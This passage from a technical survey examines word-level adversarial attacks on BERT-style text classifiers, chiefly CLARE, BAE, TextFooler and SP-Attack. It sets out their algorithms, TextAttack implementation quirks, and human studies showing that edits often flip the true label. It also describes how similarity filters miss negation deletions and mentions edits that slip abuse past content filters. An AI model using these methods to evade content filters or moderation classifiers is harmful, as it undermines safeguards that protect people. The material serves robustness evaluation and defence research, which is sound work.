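*Fragile Reasoning* uses 336 pairs of this kind and 341 in which all the characters get new names. It counts a "flip" when a model solves the original problem but not the edited one. That count needs to be compared with the number of pairs that go from wrong to right. If a model has an independent 80% chance of solving each version, 16% of pairs will be flips (0.8 × 0.2) and another 16% will change in the opposite direction, leaving its accuracy the same on both sets.

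*Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* (2026) has a similar bias in its labels. It starts from problems that a model always solves, rewrites them in several ways, including renaming, and takes the largest drop in accuracy across the types of rewrite. A drop of at most 10 percentage points makes the model "robust" on that problem, and a drop of at least 25 makes it "spurious". Accuracy can't rise from 100%, and a large drop on one type of rewrite is enough for the "spurious" label, so the label does not show that the model is sensitive to names.

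## Masked-word replacement in CLARE

CLARE can edit almost any text because a masked language model proposes the new words, whereas CheckList returns a text unchanged if it contains no name, place, number or contraction. The proposed words fit the words around them, so CLARE rarely produces anything like EDA's "homo funniness". But a word that fits can still change the meaning of a sentence, as "great" and "awful" both fit in "The film was ___".

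### Three ways to place a blank

Li and colleagues used a distilled (smaller and faster) version of RoBERTa as the masked language model. It gives each of the 50,265 entries in its vocabulary a probability of filling a blank. At each word *x*ᵢ of a text, CLARE can place the blank in three ways:

- **Replace** puts the blank where *x*ᵢ was, so "The movie is fantastic" can become "The movie is amazing".
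- **Insert** adds a blank after *x*ᵢ, so "I recommend" can become "I highly recommend".
- **Merge** puts one blank in place of *x*ᵢ and the next word. The new word can be one of the two it replaces, as when "New York" becomes "York", so Merge can act as a deletion.

Merge applies only to noun phrases, because Li and colleagues found that this gave more grammatical results.

### Which words may fill the blank

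Write *x̃* for the text with the blank and *x̃*_z for the same text with the word *z* filled in. The candidate set is

*Z* = { *z* in the vocabulary : *P*(*z* | *x̃*) > *k* and sim(*x*, *x̃*_z) > ℓ },

where *P* is the language model's probability and sim is the cosine similarity between two sentence embeddings. The probability floor *k* is meant to keep the text fluent, and the similarity floor ℓ is meant to keep its meaning. Li and colleagues set *k* to 0.005 and ℓ to 0.7. Probabilities add up to 1, so fewer than 200 words can ever pass the first floor. On average, 42 passed both.

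The similarity check compares only a 15-word window around the edit. This is stricter than comparing whole texts, because one changed word barely moves the embedding of a long review. But the check doesn't measure the combined effect of edits in different places.

The candidate set doesn't depend on the victim model. The victim comes in when CLARE chooses among the candidates:

*z* = the word in *Z* that minimizes *P*_f(*y* | *x̃*_z),

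where *P*_f(*y* | ·) is the victim's probability for the correct label *y*.

### The attack step by step

1. At each position, find the best word for Replace, Insert and Merge. Drop any action with no candidates.
2. Give each action *a* the score *s*(*a*) = −*P*_f(*y* | *a*(*x*)), where *a*(*x*) is the text after the action. The less the victim believes in the correct label, the higher the score.
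3. Keep only the best action at each position. This stops edits from piling up, as when "New York" becomes "Seattle" and then "Boston".
4. Apply the best remaining action to the text.
5. If the victim's label is now wrong, stop and return the text. Otherwise, go back to step 4.
6. Give up after a set number of actions, or when none remain.

The attack computes every score on the original text and never updates the scores, so it can't account for one edit making another more effective. It makes most of its queries before the first edit. In the running example, testing 42 candidates for both Replace and Insert at each of eleven positions would take 924 queries.

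Here are four possible edits to the running example, with invented numbers. Suppose that the victim starts out 90% confident in "negative".

| Action | New text | Language model's probability | Similarity | Victim's confidence in "negative" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace "didn't" | I **really** enjoy the 3 films … | 0.12 | 0.66 | Not queried |
| Replace "enjoy" | I didn't **mind** the 3 films … | 0.02 | 0.88 | 70% |
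| Insert after "didn't" | I didn't **just** enjoy the 3 films … | 0.09 | 0.93 | 35% |
| Merge "3 films" | I didn't enjoy the **films** Anna … | 0.07 | 0.95 | 88% |

CLARE drops "really" because it falls below the similarity threshold. The best remaining action inserts "just", which changes the victim's label to "positive", and CLARE counts this as a successful attack after one edit. But someone who writes "I didn't just enjoy the films" probably liked them a lot, so the correct label is now positive and the victim's prediction is right. The algorithm would not flag the insertion, because it is fluent, adds only a common word and leaves every original word in place.

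### Results on BERT

Li and colleagues fine-tuned BERT classifiers and attacked them on 1,000 test texts per dataset, each at most 100 words long. The table shows the results on AG News, where the classifier sorts news stories into four topics. It includes several ablations, versions of CLARE with one part removed. Perplexity measures how badly the language model GPT-2 predicts the text, so lower values mean more natural text. The original stories had a perplexity of 62.8.

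| Attack | Success rate | Words changed | Perplexity | Added grammar errors | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 56.1% | 23.3% | 331.3 | 1.43 | 0.69 |
| BERT-Attack | 63.4% | 7.9% | 90.6 | 0.25 | 0.71 |
| CLARE | 79.1% | 6.1% | 86.0 | 0.17 | 0.76 |
| CLARE, Insert only | 68.1% | 7.2% | 93.1 | 0.23 | 0.74 |
| CLARE, Replace only | 66.7% | 7.7% | 85.6 | 0.10 | 0.72 |
| CLARE, Merge only | 47.2% | 6.2% | 95.3 | 0.08 | 0.79 |
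| CLARE, no similarity floor | 82.4% | 6.9% | 86.8 | 0.13 | 0.70 |
| CLARE, no probability floor | 95.7% | 6.8% | 162.8 | 0.71 | 0.61 |

The CLARE paper reports two different attack success rates for CLARE on AG News. The ablation and adversarial-training experiments give 79.1%, but the main comparison with TextFooler gives 65.3%, with 5.9% of words changed. The higher figure fits the ablations better, since the full attack should not do worse than Insert alone. CLARE is ahead either way, but its lead over BERT-Attack is 16 points with the higher figure and 2 with the lower.

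Removing the similarity floor raised the success rate by only 3.3 points, so that check probably does little to protect the meaning. The probability floor mattered far more. Without it, nearly every attack succeeded, but perplexity almost doubled and the attack added about four times as many grammar errors. In that ablation, the attack drew 200 random words from the vocabulary at each position, because trying all of them was too slow. The result therefore shows the effect of almost arbitrary words, and a slightly lower floor would do less damage.

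Li and colleagues also added a language model to TextFooler to filter out substitutes that didn't fit. On AG News, this lowered perplexity from 331.3 to 144.6, but it also lowered the attack success rate from 56.1% to 23.1%, and the edits still added 1.07 grammar errors per text on average. Apparently, few of TextFooler's substitutes fit well enough to pass the filter.

CLARE's attacks succeeded on 65.8% of texts from DBpedia, a set of encyclopedia entries, and on 97.8% of those from SST-2. CLARE's success rate was 28 points higher than TextFooler's on MNLI but only 2 points higher on Yelp reviews, though it changed fewer words there (10.3%, compared with 16.6% for TextFooler). For sentence pairs, all the attacks edited only the longer sentence and did not change any word that appeared in both.

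These success rates are not comparable with those in other papers. Li and colleagues kept punctuation because they found that removing it made the classifiers easier to attack. They also note on their code page that their classifiers are more robust than those in the original TextFooler experiments.

### BERT-Attack and BAE

BERT-Attack is one of two other attacks from the same period that use BERT to propose words. It only replaces words, so it resembles CLARE with Replace alone. That version of CLARE did slightly better, at 66.7% against 63.4%. Li and colleagues suggest this is because BERT-Attack decides which positions to attack before it considers which words could go there, whereas CLARE scores finished edits.

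In the code for TextAttack's *Word Swap by BERT-Masked LM*, BERT-Attack and CLARE also differ in the text they give the language model. BERT-Attack leaves the original word visible, whereas CLARE hides it, so the model's proposals depend only on the context. BERT-Attack also works on sub-word tokens, the pieces into which BERT splits rare words. For a word with several pieces, it combines the top proposals for each piece and is supposed to keep the most natural combinations. TextAttack's version sorts the combinations but then discards the sorted list, so it keeps whichever ones came first.

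Like CLARE, BAE masks the whole word it replaces. It can also insert a word to the left or right of an existing one. TextAttack reuses its BAE code for CLARE's Replace, but its BAE recipe requires the new word to have a compatible part of speech and its CLARE recipe doesn't.

### What human readers preferred

The models that automatically score fluency and similarity can miss problems, so Li and colleagues also ran a human evaluation. They chose 300 AG News stories that both CLARE and TextFooler had attacked successfully, and showed five crowd workers the original alongside the two edited versions.

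| Question | CLARE | No preference | TextFooler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which is closer in meaning to the original? | 56.1% | 28.1% | 15.8% |
| Which is more fluent and grammatical? | 42.5% | 48.6% | 8.9% |

Workers were told to ignore differences in numbers and in the names of people, companies and countries. That probably helped CLARE, whose edits to news stories often change those details. In one example from the paper, the attack changed the opening of a sports story from "LOS ANGELES" to "Milwaukee NEXT". The workers also never saw the stories on which only CLARE had succeeded, and those may have needed bigger changes.

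In a separate task, workers sorted edited stories into the four topics. Their choices matched the dataset's label for 68.0% of CLARE's texts and 70.1% of TextFooler's, each with a margin of about 2.5 points, and for 71% of the original stories. Li and colleagues attribute the low figure for the originals to overlap between topics such as business and technology. CLARE's edits therefore seem to rarely change the topic. A tester can infer little from this about sentiment, where one inserted word can reverse the label. A news story usually has many words that point to its topic, so it can lose one without changing topic.

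Some examples in the paper look doubtful. In one, a positive restaurant review says that having a new server "did not impact our service at all". CLARE changed "impact" to "enhance", which turns a reassurance into a mild complaint. It also added "looking" before "consistently good". The victim model labelled the review negative and the attack counted as a success, although most of the review is still favourable.

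### Why the edits fall on nouns

On AG News, 64% of CLARE's replacements changed a noun, 17% an adjective and 7% a verb. About 48% of insertions went into noun phrases. Li and colleagues think this is because topic classifiers rely heavily on characteristic nouns. In a story about the US government's cybersecurity chief, the candidate replacements for "cybersecurity" included "security", "surveillance" and "encryption". TextFooler could not attack the word because it isn't in TextFooler's fixed vocabulary.

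The words CLARE edits depend on the task, because it chooses the edits that most reduce the victim classifier's confidence. On sentiment data, the edits would probably fall on adjectives, verbs and negations. A list of successful edits therefore gives a rough indication of what the classifier relies on.

### Training on CLARE's own examples

Li and colleagues also added CLARE's edited AG News stories to the training set, each with its original label, and attacked the retrained BERT and TextCNN classifiers. They used either the full training set or a random tenth of it.

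| Classifier | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | CLARE's success before | CLARE's success after | Words changed before | Words changed after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, full data | 95.0% | 94.8% | 79.1% | 61.1% | 6.1% | 11.2% |
| TextCNN, full data | 91.2% | 90.7% | 92.7% | 82.4% | 5.0% | 5.8% |
| BERT, 10% of data | 92.5% | 92.5% | 96.1% | 83.8% | 5.4% | 13.0% |
| TextCNN, 10% of data | 83.6% | 85.6% | 99.0% | 95.5% | 5.6% | 5.9% |

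BERT became harder to attack and barely lost accuracy, but CLARE still succeeded on most stories. The small TextCNN classifier gained two points of accuracy when it was trained on little data, which is the case Wei and Zou designed EDA for. The table also shows that accuracy is a poor guide to robustness. Training BERT on a tenth of the data lowered its accuracy by only 2.5 points but raised CLARE's success rate by 17 points.

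Testing a retrained model with the same attack that produced its training examples could overstate its robustness. In preliminary experiments, however, Li and colleagues found that other attacks had even more trouble with the retrained model than CLARE did. Speed is a bigger obstacle. CLARE took about seven seconds per text on one graphics card, so editing the 120,000 stories in the AG News training set would take about ten days. Using the standard version of RoBERTa to fill the blanks halved the speed and raised the success rate by only 0.2 points. Using BERT was slower still, and CLARE then had to change 8.3% of the words instead of 6.1%. The model under attack was also a BERT, and Li and colleagues suspect that a model is poor at generating attacks on itself.

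### What TextAttack changed

The CLARE augmenter in TextAttack has the same three actions as the 2020 attack, but its constructor accepts only a language model and a tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Without a victim model, it cannot perform the last part of CLARE's selection. TextAttack's CLARE attack recipe does query a victim. Its greedy search rescores all the candidates after each edit, which the original algorithm does not, so it needs more queries but can adjust its choices to earlier edits.

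| | Li and colleagues | TextAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Probability floor for Replace | 0.005 | 0.0005 |
| Probability floor for Insert | 0.005 | None |
| Probability floor for Merge | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| Most candidates per blank | No fixed limit | 50 |
| Where Insert puts the new word | After the chosen word | Before the chosen word |
| Pairs that Merge can combine | Noun phrases | Many pairs, including adverb and verb |

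The code sets the probability floor for insertions to 0.0, so it takes the 50 most probable words, however unlikely the last ones are. If the model is nearly certain about a blank, words far down the list may fit very badly. The harm should be smaller than in the ablation with random words, because these are still the model's top 50. The insertion code in TextAttack also keeps fragments of words, cleans them up and treats them as whole words, so a copy can contain a stray ending such as "ly".

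Insert, which has no probability floor, is also the most common edit and probably accounts for more than half of all copies. The augmenter gives every candidate text the same chance of being chosen, and in the running example Insert produces up to 550 candidates. Replace produces at most 400, because three of the eleven words ("didn't", "the" and "in") are on the stop-word list and can't be changed. Merge adds a few more.

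The similarity check in TextAttack gives any edited text of fewer than 15 words a similarity of 1, which always passes. The running example has eleven words, so none of its edits is checked for meaning. Both "I didn't just enjoy the 3 films" and "I didn't hate the 3 films" pass. The code counts the words after the edit, so a 14-word text is checked after an insertion but not after a replacement, and a 15-word text is not checked after a merge. Testers who work with tweets, search queries or chat messages can expect many unchecked copies. The recipe fixes the setting that controls this, `skip_text_shorter_than_window`, so they would have to build their own augmenter to turn it off.

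In texts of at least 20 words, where the augmenter may make more than one edit, the check can also use slightly misaligned windows. It takes a window around the same word position in the original and the edited text, but that position refers to different words if an earlier edit inserted a word further left.

Merge ignores the rules about protected words. TextAttack passes every transformation a list of the positions that may change, but its `WordMergeMaskedLM` class never uses the list. It looks for suitable pairs across the whole text, including stop words and words that it has already edited. The new word can't be the first word of the pair but can be the second, which deletes the first. "Never enjoyed" can therefore become "enjoyed", and "awful film" can become "film". If the part-of-speech tagger marks "didn't" as a verb, Merge can also turn "didn't enjoy" into "loved" in the running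 example.

### Does the wrong model class spoil the predictions?

Both of TextAttack's CLARE recipes load their language model with `AutoModelForCausalLM`. A causal language model predicts each word only from the words to its left. If TextAttack's model worked that way, it would fill the blank in "I didn't ___ enjoy" without using "enjoy" or anything after it, and CLARE would lose its main advantage over EDA.

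In practice the class should make no difference. According to Hugging Face's documentation, the model works as an encoder, which reads the words on both sides of the blank, unless the `is_decoder` setting is turned on. The setting is off by default, and TextAttack doesn't turn it on. The distilled RoBERTa model that the recipes use by default also comes with the trained layer that predicts words, so it should propose the same words as it would under the masked-model class. Hugging Face's library may print a warning that suggests setting `is_decoder=True`, but following that advice would break CLARE.

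The augmenter also lets users supply another model by name. If that model has no trained word-prediction layer, as with a RoBERTa fine-tuned as an emotion classifier, the library fills the missing layer with random numbers and the proposed words are meaningless. Loading the model through both classes and comparing their top words for one masked sentence would reveal either problem in a minute.

### Many successful attacks change a single word

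CLARE can edit many words, but changing one is often enough to change a classifier's prediction. Xu, Alnegheimish and colleagues (2025) attacked BERT classifiers with three existing methods in *Single Word Change Is All You Need* and counted how many successful attacks changed only one word. They considered an attack successful only if the similarity between the original and edited texts was above 0.8.

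| Attack | Film reviews: success rate | Film reviews: successes with one word changed | AG News: success rate | AG News: successes with one word changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 72.4% | 49.2% | 65.2% | 17.0% |
| BAE | 41.3% | 66.6% | 19.3% | 35.8% |
| CLARE | 90.0% | 66.2% | 84.4% | 38.6% |

Multiplying CLARE's two figures shows that one changed word was enough to make the classifier mislabel about 60% of the film reviews it had got right, and 33% of the news stories. Many of the edits used the same word. A classifier repeatedly labeled business stories as technology news after CLARE inserted "online".

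To find out how far this goes, Xu and colleagues measured the power of each word *w* in BERT's vocabulary of about 30,000:

κ(*w*) = share of correctly classified texts whose label changes when *w* replaces some word in them.

The classifier's robustness to single-word changes is then

ρ = 1 − (average of κ over the vocabulary).

Trying every word in every position took 197 hours on one graphics processor for AG News and 115 hours for film reviews. In each dataset, 95% of words could change the label of at least 6.5% of AG News stories or 12.4% of film reviews. The most powerful 0.1% of words, about 30, could change the label of up to 38.7% of AG News stories and 49.4% of film reviews. The resulting ρ was 90.9% for AG News and 83.8% for film reviews.

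These figures overstate the classifier's mistakes because κ ignores meaning and fluency. It counts a label change even when "awful" is replaced with "great", or when the only word that carries the sentiment is replaced with "table". Xu and colleagues acknowledge that only some of these texts would make a legitimate attack. Chandler's MIT article *A new way to test how well AI systems classify text* (2025) instead reports that one-tenth of 1% of the vocabulary accounted for almost half of all label changes in some applications. The study's figures rule this out if every combination of word and text counts equally. On film reviews, an average word changes the label of 16.2% of texts. Even if 30 words changed the label of every text, they would account for less than 1% of the changes.

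SP-Attack, which Xu and colleagues built around this weakness, gives a stronger result. It estimates κ for every word, then tries only the 50 words with the highest κ in each position of a new text. Among the versions that change the classifier's prediction, it keeps the one with the best balance of similarity and fluency. With a single replacement, it succeeded on 93.5% of film reviews and 82.7% of AG News stories, about as often as CLARE did with unlimited edits. Human annotators judged that 93% of its edited film reviews kept their original label, compared with 83% for CLARE and 69% for TextFooler. However, SP-Attack needs the classifier's gradients to estimate κ, so someone with access only to the outputs could not run it as described.

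This suggests that the classifier relies too heavily on individual words. "Online" probably appeared more often in technology stories than in business stories, so the classifier learned to treat it as strong evidence of technology wherever it appears. A person would not reclassify a story about a bank's profits because it now mentions online customers. A tester can look for this kind of oversensitivity directly by counting which new words recur in CLARE's successful attacks. The tester can then insert each of these words into other texts from the same class and see how often the label changes, which requires no further search.

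Xu and colleagues also tried to remove the weakness with SP-Defence, which continues training on copies of texts with one word changed. The new word is either random, the one predicted from the gradient to do the most damage, or one that is much more common in another class. On AG News, this cut SP-Attack's success rate against BERT from 82.7% to 33.7%, and accuracy rose slightly. Continued training with only random replacements, a much simpler method, cut the success rate to 66.2%. SP-Defence also lowered the success rates of TextFooler, BAE and CLARE in 20 of 24 tests, even when those attacks could change several words.

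SP-Defence did not work everywhere. On film reviews, SP-Attack still succeeded against BERT 61.8% of the time, and its success rate against DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, barely changed, from 73.2% to 73.4%. Training with random replacements raised that rate to 92.2%. DistilBERT's ρ still rose from 85.6% to 99.8% with SP-Defence and to 96.5% with random replacements. After either kind of training, the average word could rarely change a label, but an attacker who could choose the word still usually succeeded.

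## Whether the edited text keeps its label

Random deletion, EDA, CheckList and CLARE can all change a text's correct label, as when "didn't" disappears from the running example. A drop in accuracy measured against the original labels therefore includes both real mistakes and correct answers to texts whose correct label has changed.

### Splitting a drop in accuracy

Suppose a classifier labels 900 of 1,000 reviews correctly. A tester edits every review, keeps the old labels and counts only 800 correct answers, so accuracy falls from 90% to 80%. People then read the edited copies and find that 60 (6%) now deserve the other label. The tester can subtract these 6 points from the 10-point drop and attribute the remaining 4 to classifier errors only if the classifier gave all 60 copies their new label.

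The old labels mislead in both directions. A classifier that gives one of the 60 copies its new label is right, and the test counts it as wrong. A classifier that keeps the old label is wrong, and the test counts it as right. If *F* is the number of changed texts on which the classifier follows the change, *M* the number on which it misses the change and *N* the number of all texts, then with two labels

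true accuracy = measured accuracy + (*F* − *M*) / *N*.

| Changed copies that get their new label | Measured accuracy | True accuracy | True drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 of 60 | 80% | 86.0% | 4.0 points |
| 54 of 60 | 80% | 84.8% | 5.2 points |
| 30 of 60 | 80% | 80.0% | 10.0 points |
| 0 of 60 | 80% | 74.0% | 16.0 points |

The second row describes a classifier that handles the 60 copies as well as it handled the originals, and about half of its measured drop is real. The last row describes an overstable classifier, which looks better than it is when scored against the old labels. If the tester knows only that 6% of the labels changed, the true drop could be anywhere from 4 to 16 points. To find the exact drop, the tester has to score the classifier's answers on those 60 copies against the new labels.

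Attacks make label changes more likely, because the edit that most changes a good sentiment classifier's output is often one that reverses the sentiment. An attack's successful edits can therefore change the true label much more often than its candidate edits do.

### How often people disagree with the old label

Huang, He and colleagues (2022), in *AEON*, checked how many reported errors were real. They ran three attacks and CheckList, all from TextAttack with default settings, against BERT classifiers for reviews, inference and question matching. Of 8,000 edited texts, 3,262 counted as errors. They sampled 100 of these from each of five datasets, and three crowd workers labelled each text. For 44% of the 500 sampled texts, most workers chose a different label from the original's, so the classifier may well have been right.

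The paper gives 1,435 as the number of genuine errors among the 8,000 texts. This looks like a mistake, because 1,435 is the number of false alarms, or 44% of the 3,262 errors counted. The other 56%, about 1,830, would be the genuine errors, which would lower the error rate from 41% to 23%.

The 44% probably overstates the damage the edits did, since the workers labelled only edited texts and people also disagree with some of a dataset's original labels. The figure also pools the four methods. CheckList's swaps should usually preserve the labels of reviews, but less often those of the sentence pairs in the other datasets.

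In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) had people label unedited texts as well as edited ones. They ran nine word-level attacks, including CLARE, on classifiers for film and service reviews, and recruited 378 people to judge the successful edits. Each person first saw a mix of five edited and five original texts, never two versions of the same text, and marked each as positive or negative and as human-written or computer-altered. Each person later compared four edited texts with their originals and rated from 1 to 4 how well the edits preserved the meaning. The table shows five of the attacks. PWWS uses WordNet synonyms.

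| Texts | Readers' label matches the dataset's | Readers think a computer altered it | Meaning kept (1–4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originals | 88.8% | 21.4% | – |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 61.5% | 2.5 |
| PWWS | 74.8% | 65.5% | 2.1 |
| BERT-Attack | 71.1% | 63.9% | 2.1 |
| BAE | 55.4% | 50.6% | 1.7 |
| CLARE | 55.4% | 55.9% | 1.7 |
| All nine attacks | 71.9% | 60.3% | 2.1 |

With two labels, guessing gives 50%, so readers of CLARE's texts barely beat chance. The 88.8% for originals makes it possible to estimate the share *c* of edited texts whose label had reversed. If readers misjudge edited texts as often as originals, and each edit either reverses the label or leaves it alone, then

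match rate = 0.888 × (1 − *c*) + 0.112 × *c*.

Solving for *c* gives about 22% for all nine attacks and 43% for CLARE. Some of those texts probably lost any clear label instead of gaining a new one, and this estimate cannot separate the two cases.

Readers who saw the edited text next to the original also found that CLARE introduced the fewest grammar errors (16%, against 51% for TextFooler). Its edits read well but often change the sentiment.

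Other studies report better results for CLARE. Li and colleagues' workers rarely judged that its edits had changed the topic of a news text, and in Xu and colleagues' study CLARE's film reviews kept their label more often than TextFooler's, the reverse of the order in the table. Dyrmishi and colleagues sampled evenly from light and heavy edits, up to 40% of the words, while CLARE normally changes few. That might have worsened CLARE's result, although they found no link between the share of words changed and how often readers' labels matched. The studies differ in their texts, victim models and settings, so a tester shouldn't assume that a label-change rate from one applies to another.

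### Changing the meaning without changing the label

*Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) presented TextFooler as an attack that preserves meaning, grammar and the label people would choose. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) tested the first two claims in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*. They took 100 successful edits from each of three review datasets and showed each edited text beside its original, with the differences highlighted. Ten crowd workers per pair rated their agreement that the changes preserved the original meaning, from 1 ("Strongly Disagree") to 5 ("Strongly Agree").

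Human ratings of how well TextFooler's edits preserved meaning averaged 3.28, below the minimum of 4 ("Agree") that Morris and colleagues had proposed. Another attack, which finds synonyms with a genetic algorithm, averaged 2.70. In one film review, TextFooler changed "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". BERT's prediction changed from positive to negative, and the edit was counted as a successful attack.

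Morris and colleagues avoided asking workers how similar the two texts were, because people tend to call texts similar when they share most of their words. Even with the clearer question they asked instead, on average only about five of the ten workers chose the most common answer, so the rating of a single pair is a rough measurement.

In *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) had workers rate 100 single-word swaps from each of four attacks. Workers saw each swap with a few words of context and rated on a seven-point scale whether it preserved the meaning. A swap passed if its average rating was at least 5 ("Somewhat Agree"). TextFooler's swaps passed 24% of the time and BAE's 3%. An attack that changes *i* words is valid only if all of them pass, so with a pass rate of *q*, its chance of being valid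 is about *q*^*i*. For TextFooler, that is 24% with one changed word and 1.4% with three. Averaging over the number of words each attack changed, Hauser and colleagues estimated that about 4% of TextFooler's successes were valid, and 1% of BAE's.

Much of the label change comes from the choice of replacement words. In *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, Chiang and Lee (2022) examined 26,600 word substitutions that PWWS made in news stories. Only 20.2% of the new words were synonyms of the old word in the sense the story used, and 75.4% matched another sense. When they had BERT fill in a blank, as CLARE does with its own model, its top 30 proposals included an average of 0.08 synonyms of the right sense. Checking against WordNet is a strict test because it omits many acceptable substitutes, but BERT's proposals were mostly unrelated words.

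These results seem to conflict with Dyrmishi and colleagues' finding that readers gave 86% of TextFooler's texts the same label as the dataset. The two studies used different data, but the main reason is probably that meaning is easier to damage than sentiment. If "showed" becomes "prove" in the running example, no careful reader would call the result a paraphrase, but the sentence is still negative. Someone testing a sentiment classifier needs the share of changed labels, while someone claiming that a classifier fails on *paraphrases* needs the much lower figure for preserved meaning.

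None of these studies had people label copies made by random deletion or EDA, and Dyrmishi and colleagues warn that readers may perceive insertions and deletions differently from replacements. The nearest evidence on deletion is the crowd-worker test of input reduction, which removed far more words than a 10% deletion does. For EDA, the only evidence is Wei and Zou's plot of a network's outputs. Random edits aren't selected for changing the label, so they probably change it less often than the attacks above, but a tester who needs that rate has to read a sample of the edited texts.

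A sample of 100 failures is enough for a rough estimate of the share that are false alarms. If 20 of them are, the true share is probably between 13% and 29%. The tester should also read some copies on which the classifier kept its answer, because those include overstable errors that are missed when the copies are scored against the old labels.

### What survived filtering in AdvGLUE

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial GLUE*, tried to keep only the valid examples. They applied 14 kinds of attack to tasks from GLUE, a standard collection of language-understanding tests, and filtered the automatically generated texts first by program and then by hand. Their summary is that around 90% of the generated examples either change the meaning or mislead people too. The breakdown in their appendix doesn't support this. Here are the averages for five word-level attacks on SST-2:

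| Reason for removal | Share of generated examples |
|---|---|
| Did not fool all three of the models used to build the test | 61.5% |
| Changed more than 15% of the words | 16.0% |
| Fewer than four of five readers agreed on a label | 8.1% |
| Readers agreed on a label other than the original | 3.9% |
| Kept | 10.4% |

The first filter removes edits that fool BERT but not RoBERTa, because Wang and colleagues wanted examples that exploit weaknesses common to several models. Such edits may still keep their labels. The second filter is a crude guess at which edits damage the meaning. Only the last two reasons for removal come from readers, who saw about 22% of the examples. They confirmed the label of just under half of those, disagreed among themselves on 36% and settled on a different label for about 18%. Across the five GLUE tasks, between 3% and 6% of all word-level examples clearly changed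 label. Ambiguous examples are more common and equally useless for counting errors.

The filtering also shows that some failures are real. TextFooler succeeded on 95% of the SST-2 sentences before filtering and 9% after, and the first two filters account for most of the drop. A large BERT model got 93.2% of ordinary SST-2 sentences right but 33.0% of the final AdvGLUE ones, while the more recent DeBERTa got 57.9% of the AdvGLUE ones right. Wang and colleagues kept only examples that had already fooled three related models, so these scores are a poor guide to how often a typical edit causes an error.

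### Where automatic filters fail

Reading every edited text is slow, so most testers use programs to discard those whose labels may no longer be correct. These programs usually require a minimum sentence similarity to the original text, as CLARE does.

A simplified encoder shows why a missing negation gets through. Suppose it gives each of a text's *n* words a vector of the same length, at right angles to all the others, and represents the text by their sum. Deleting one word then leaves a similarity of

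√((*n* − 1) / *n*),

whichever word it is. In the running example, deleting "didn't" gives 0.95 and so does deleting "Anna". Both copies pass CLARE's floor of 0.7 and both fail a floor of 0.98. No threshold lets one through and stops the other. In texts of 26 words or more, the deletion of any single word passes even 0.98.

Real encoders take context into account, but Chiang and Lee found a similar weakness in the Universal Sentence Encoder, which many attacks use as their filter. They replaced between one and ten of the attacked words in news stories that TextFooler had attacked, using synonyms, antonyms or random words. The similarity scores for antonyms were close to those for synonyms. Even with ten words replaced by random common words, the average score was roughly 0.80 or more, and many attacks accept any text that scores above 0.85 or an even lower threshold.

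Comparing individual words works better for antonyms. TextFooler uses embeddings adjusted to push antonyms apart, and in Chiang and Lee's test these separated antonyms from true synonyms almost perfectly (0.98, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance) but were much worse at spotting synonyms of the wrong sense (0.63). Unadjusted BERT embeddings don't even separate antonyms. Huang, He and colleagues report a similarity of 0.846 between "reject" and "accept". A word-by-word check also has nothing to compare when an edit deletes "didn't" or inserts "just".

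BERTScore, another common measure, matches each word of one text with the most similar word of the other. If a sentence already contains a "not", an added "not" can match that one, and the score stays high.

AEON, the filter from Huang, He and colleagues, compares the short stretch of text around each edit with the original and gives extra weight to the least similar stretch, so that unchanged words don't mask the edit. A second score estimates how natural the new text is. Discarding low-scoring texts cut the share of false alarms among reported errors from 44.0% to 26.2%, so a reader still has to catch the remaining false alarms.

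Perplexity measures only whether a text looks normal. It would probably flag BAE's change of "100% charged" to "100% indicted" in a text about a phone. It probably wouldn't flag "I enjoy the 3 films Anna showed us in Paris", which reads at least as smoothly as the original. Perplexity can also flag typos that don't change the label. A misspelling such as "bybble" for "bubble" is very improbable to a language model, but AdvGLUE's readers still agreed on the label, so the example stayed in the benchmark.

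Grammar checkers have the same limitation and also miss many grammatical errors. Chiang and Lee changed an average of 4.37 verbs to the wrong form in each of 1,039 news texts in which LanguageTool, a free checker, had found no errors. LanguageTool then reported 0.97 errors per text. In Dyrmishi and colleagues' study, LanguageTool found errors in 17.7% of the edited texts, while readers who compared texts with their originals saw new errors in 40.6%.

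Strict settings help preserve meaning. Morris and colleagues raised TextFooler's minimum similarity to 0.9 for words and 0.98 for sentences and added a grammar check, LanguageTool. On film reviews, the average rating for preserved meaning rose from 3.37 to 4.18 and the attack's success rate fell from 86.6% to 10.6%. Removing the grammar check raised the success rate only to 11.6%, while removing the word-similarity minimum raised it to 52.9%. Strict minimums also reject good edits, so the 76-point fall doesn't mean that 76% of the attacks were invalid. Hauser and colleagues' workers accepted some swaps with word similarity well below 0.9.

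A large language model can judge the label directly and should catch a missing "didn't" far more reliably than cosine similarity does, but the published evidence here is about how suspicious a text looks, not whether it keeps its label. Tonni, Faustini and Dras (2025), in *Graded Suspiciousness of Adversarial Texts to Humans*, had crowd workers rate film reviews one at a time, from 1 (certainly written by a person) to 5 (certainly altered by a computer). Originals averaged 2.05 and edited texts 2.42, with TextFooler at 2.24 and BAE at 2.68. Workers often disagreed, with all three ratings matching on only 43 of the 315 sentences that had three ratings each.

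Standard similarity scores hardly predicted these ratings, with correlations between −0.14 and 0.14. A 2023 version of GPT-4 was better at telling edited texts from originals than at predicting how suspicious people would find them. A newer model may do better, but Tonni and colleagues' result is a reason to check any model judge against a sample labelled by people. This matters most when the judge is similar to the model under test, because the judge may then accept the same edits that the tested model misclassifies.

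### When plausible noise is enough

A tester can argue that the edited copies needn't be perfect paraphrases, because classifiers have to cope with dropped words, typos and bad dictation in real input. Morris and colleagues accept that some uses call for fewer constraints. Tonni and colleagues cite an argument that someone slipping abuse past a content filter doesn't need the edit to be invisible, as long as readers still understand the insult.

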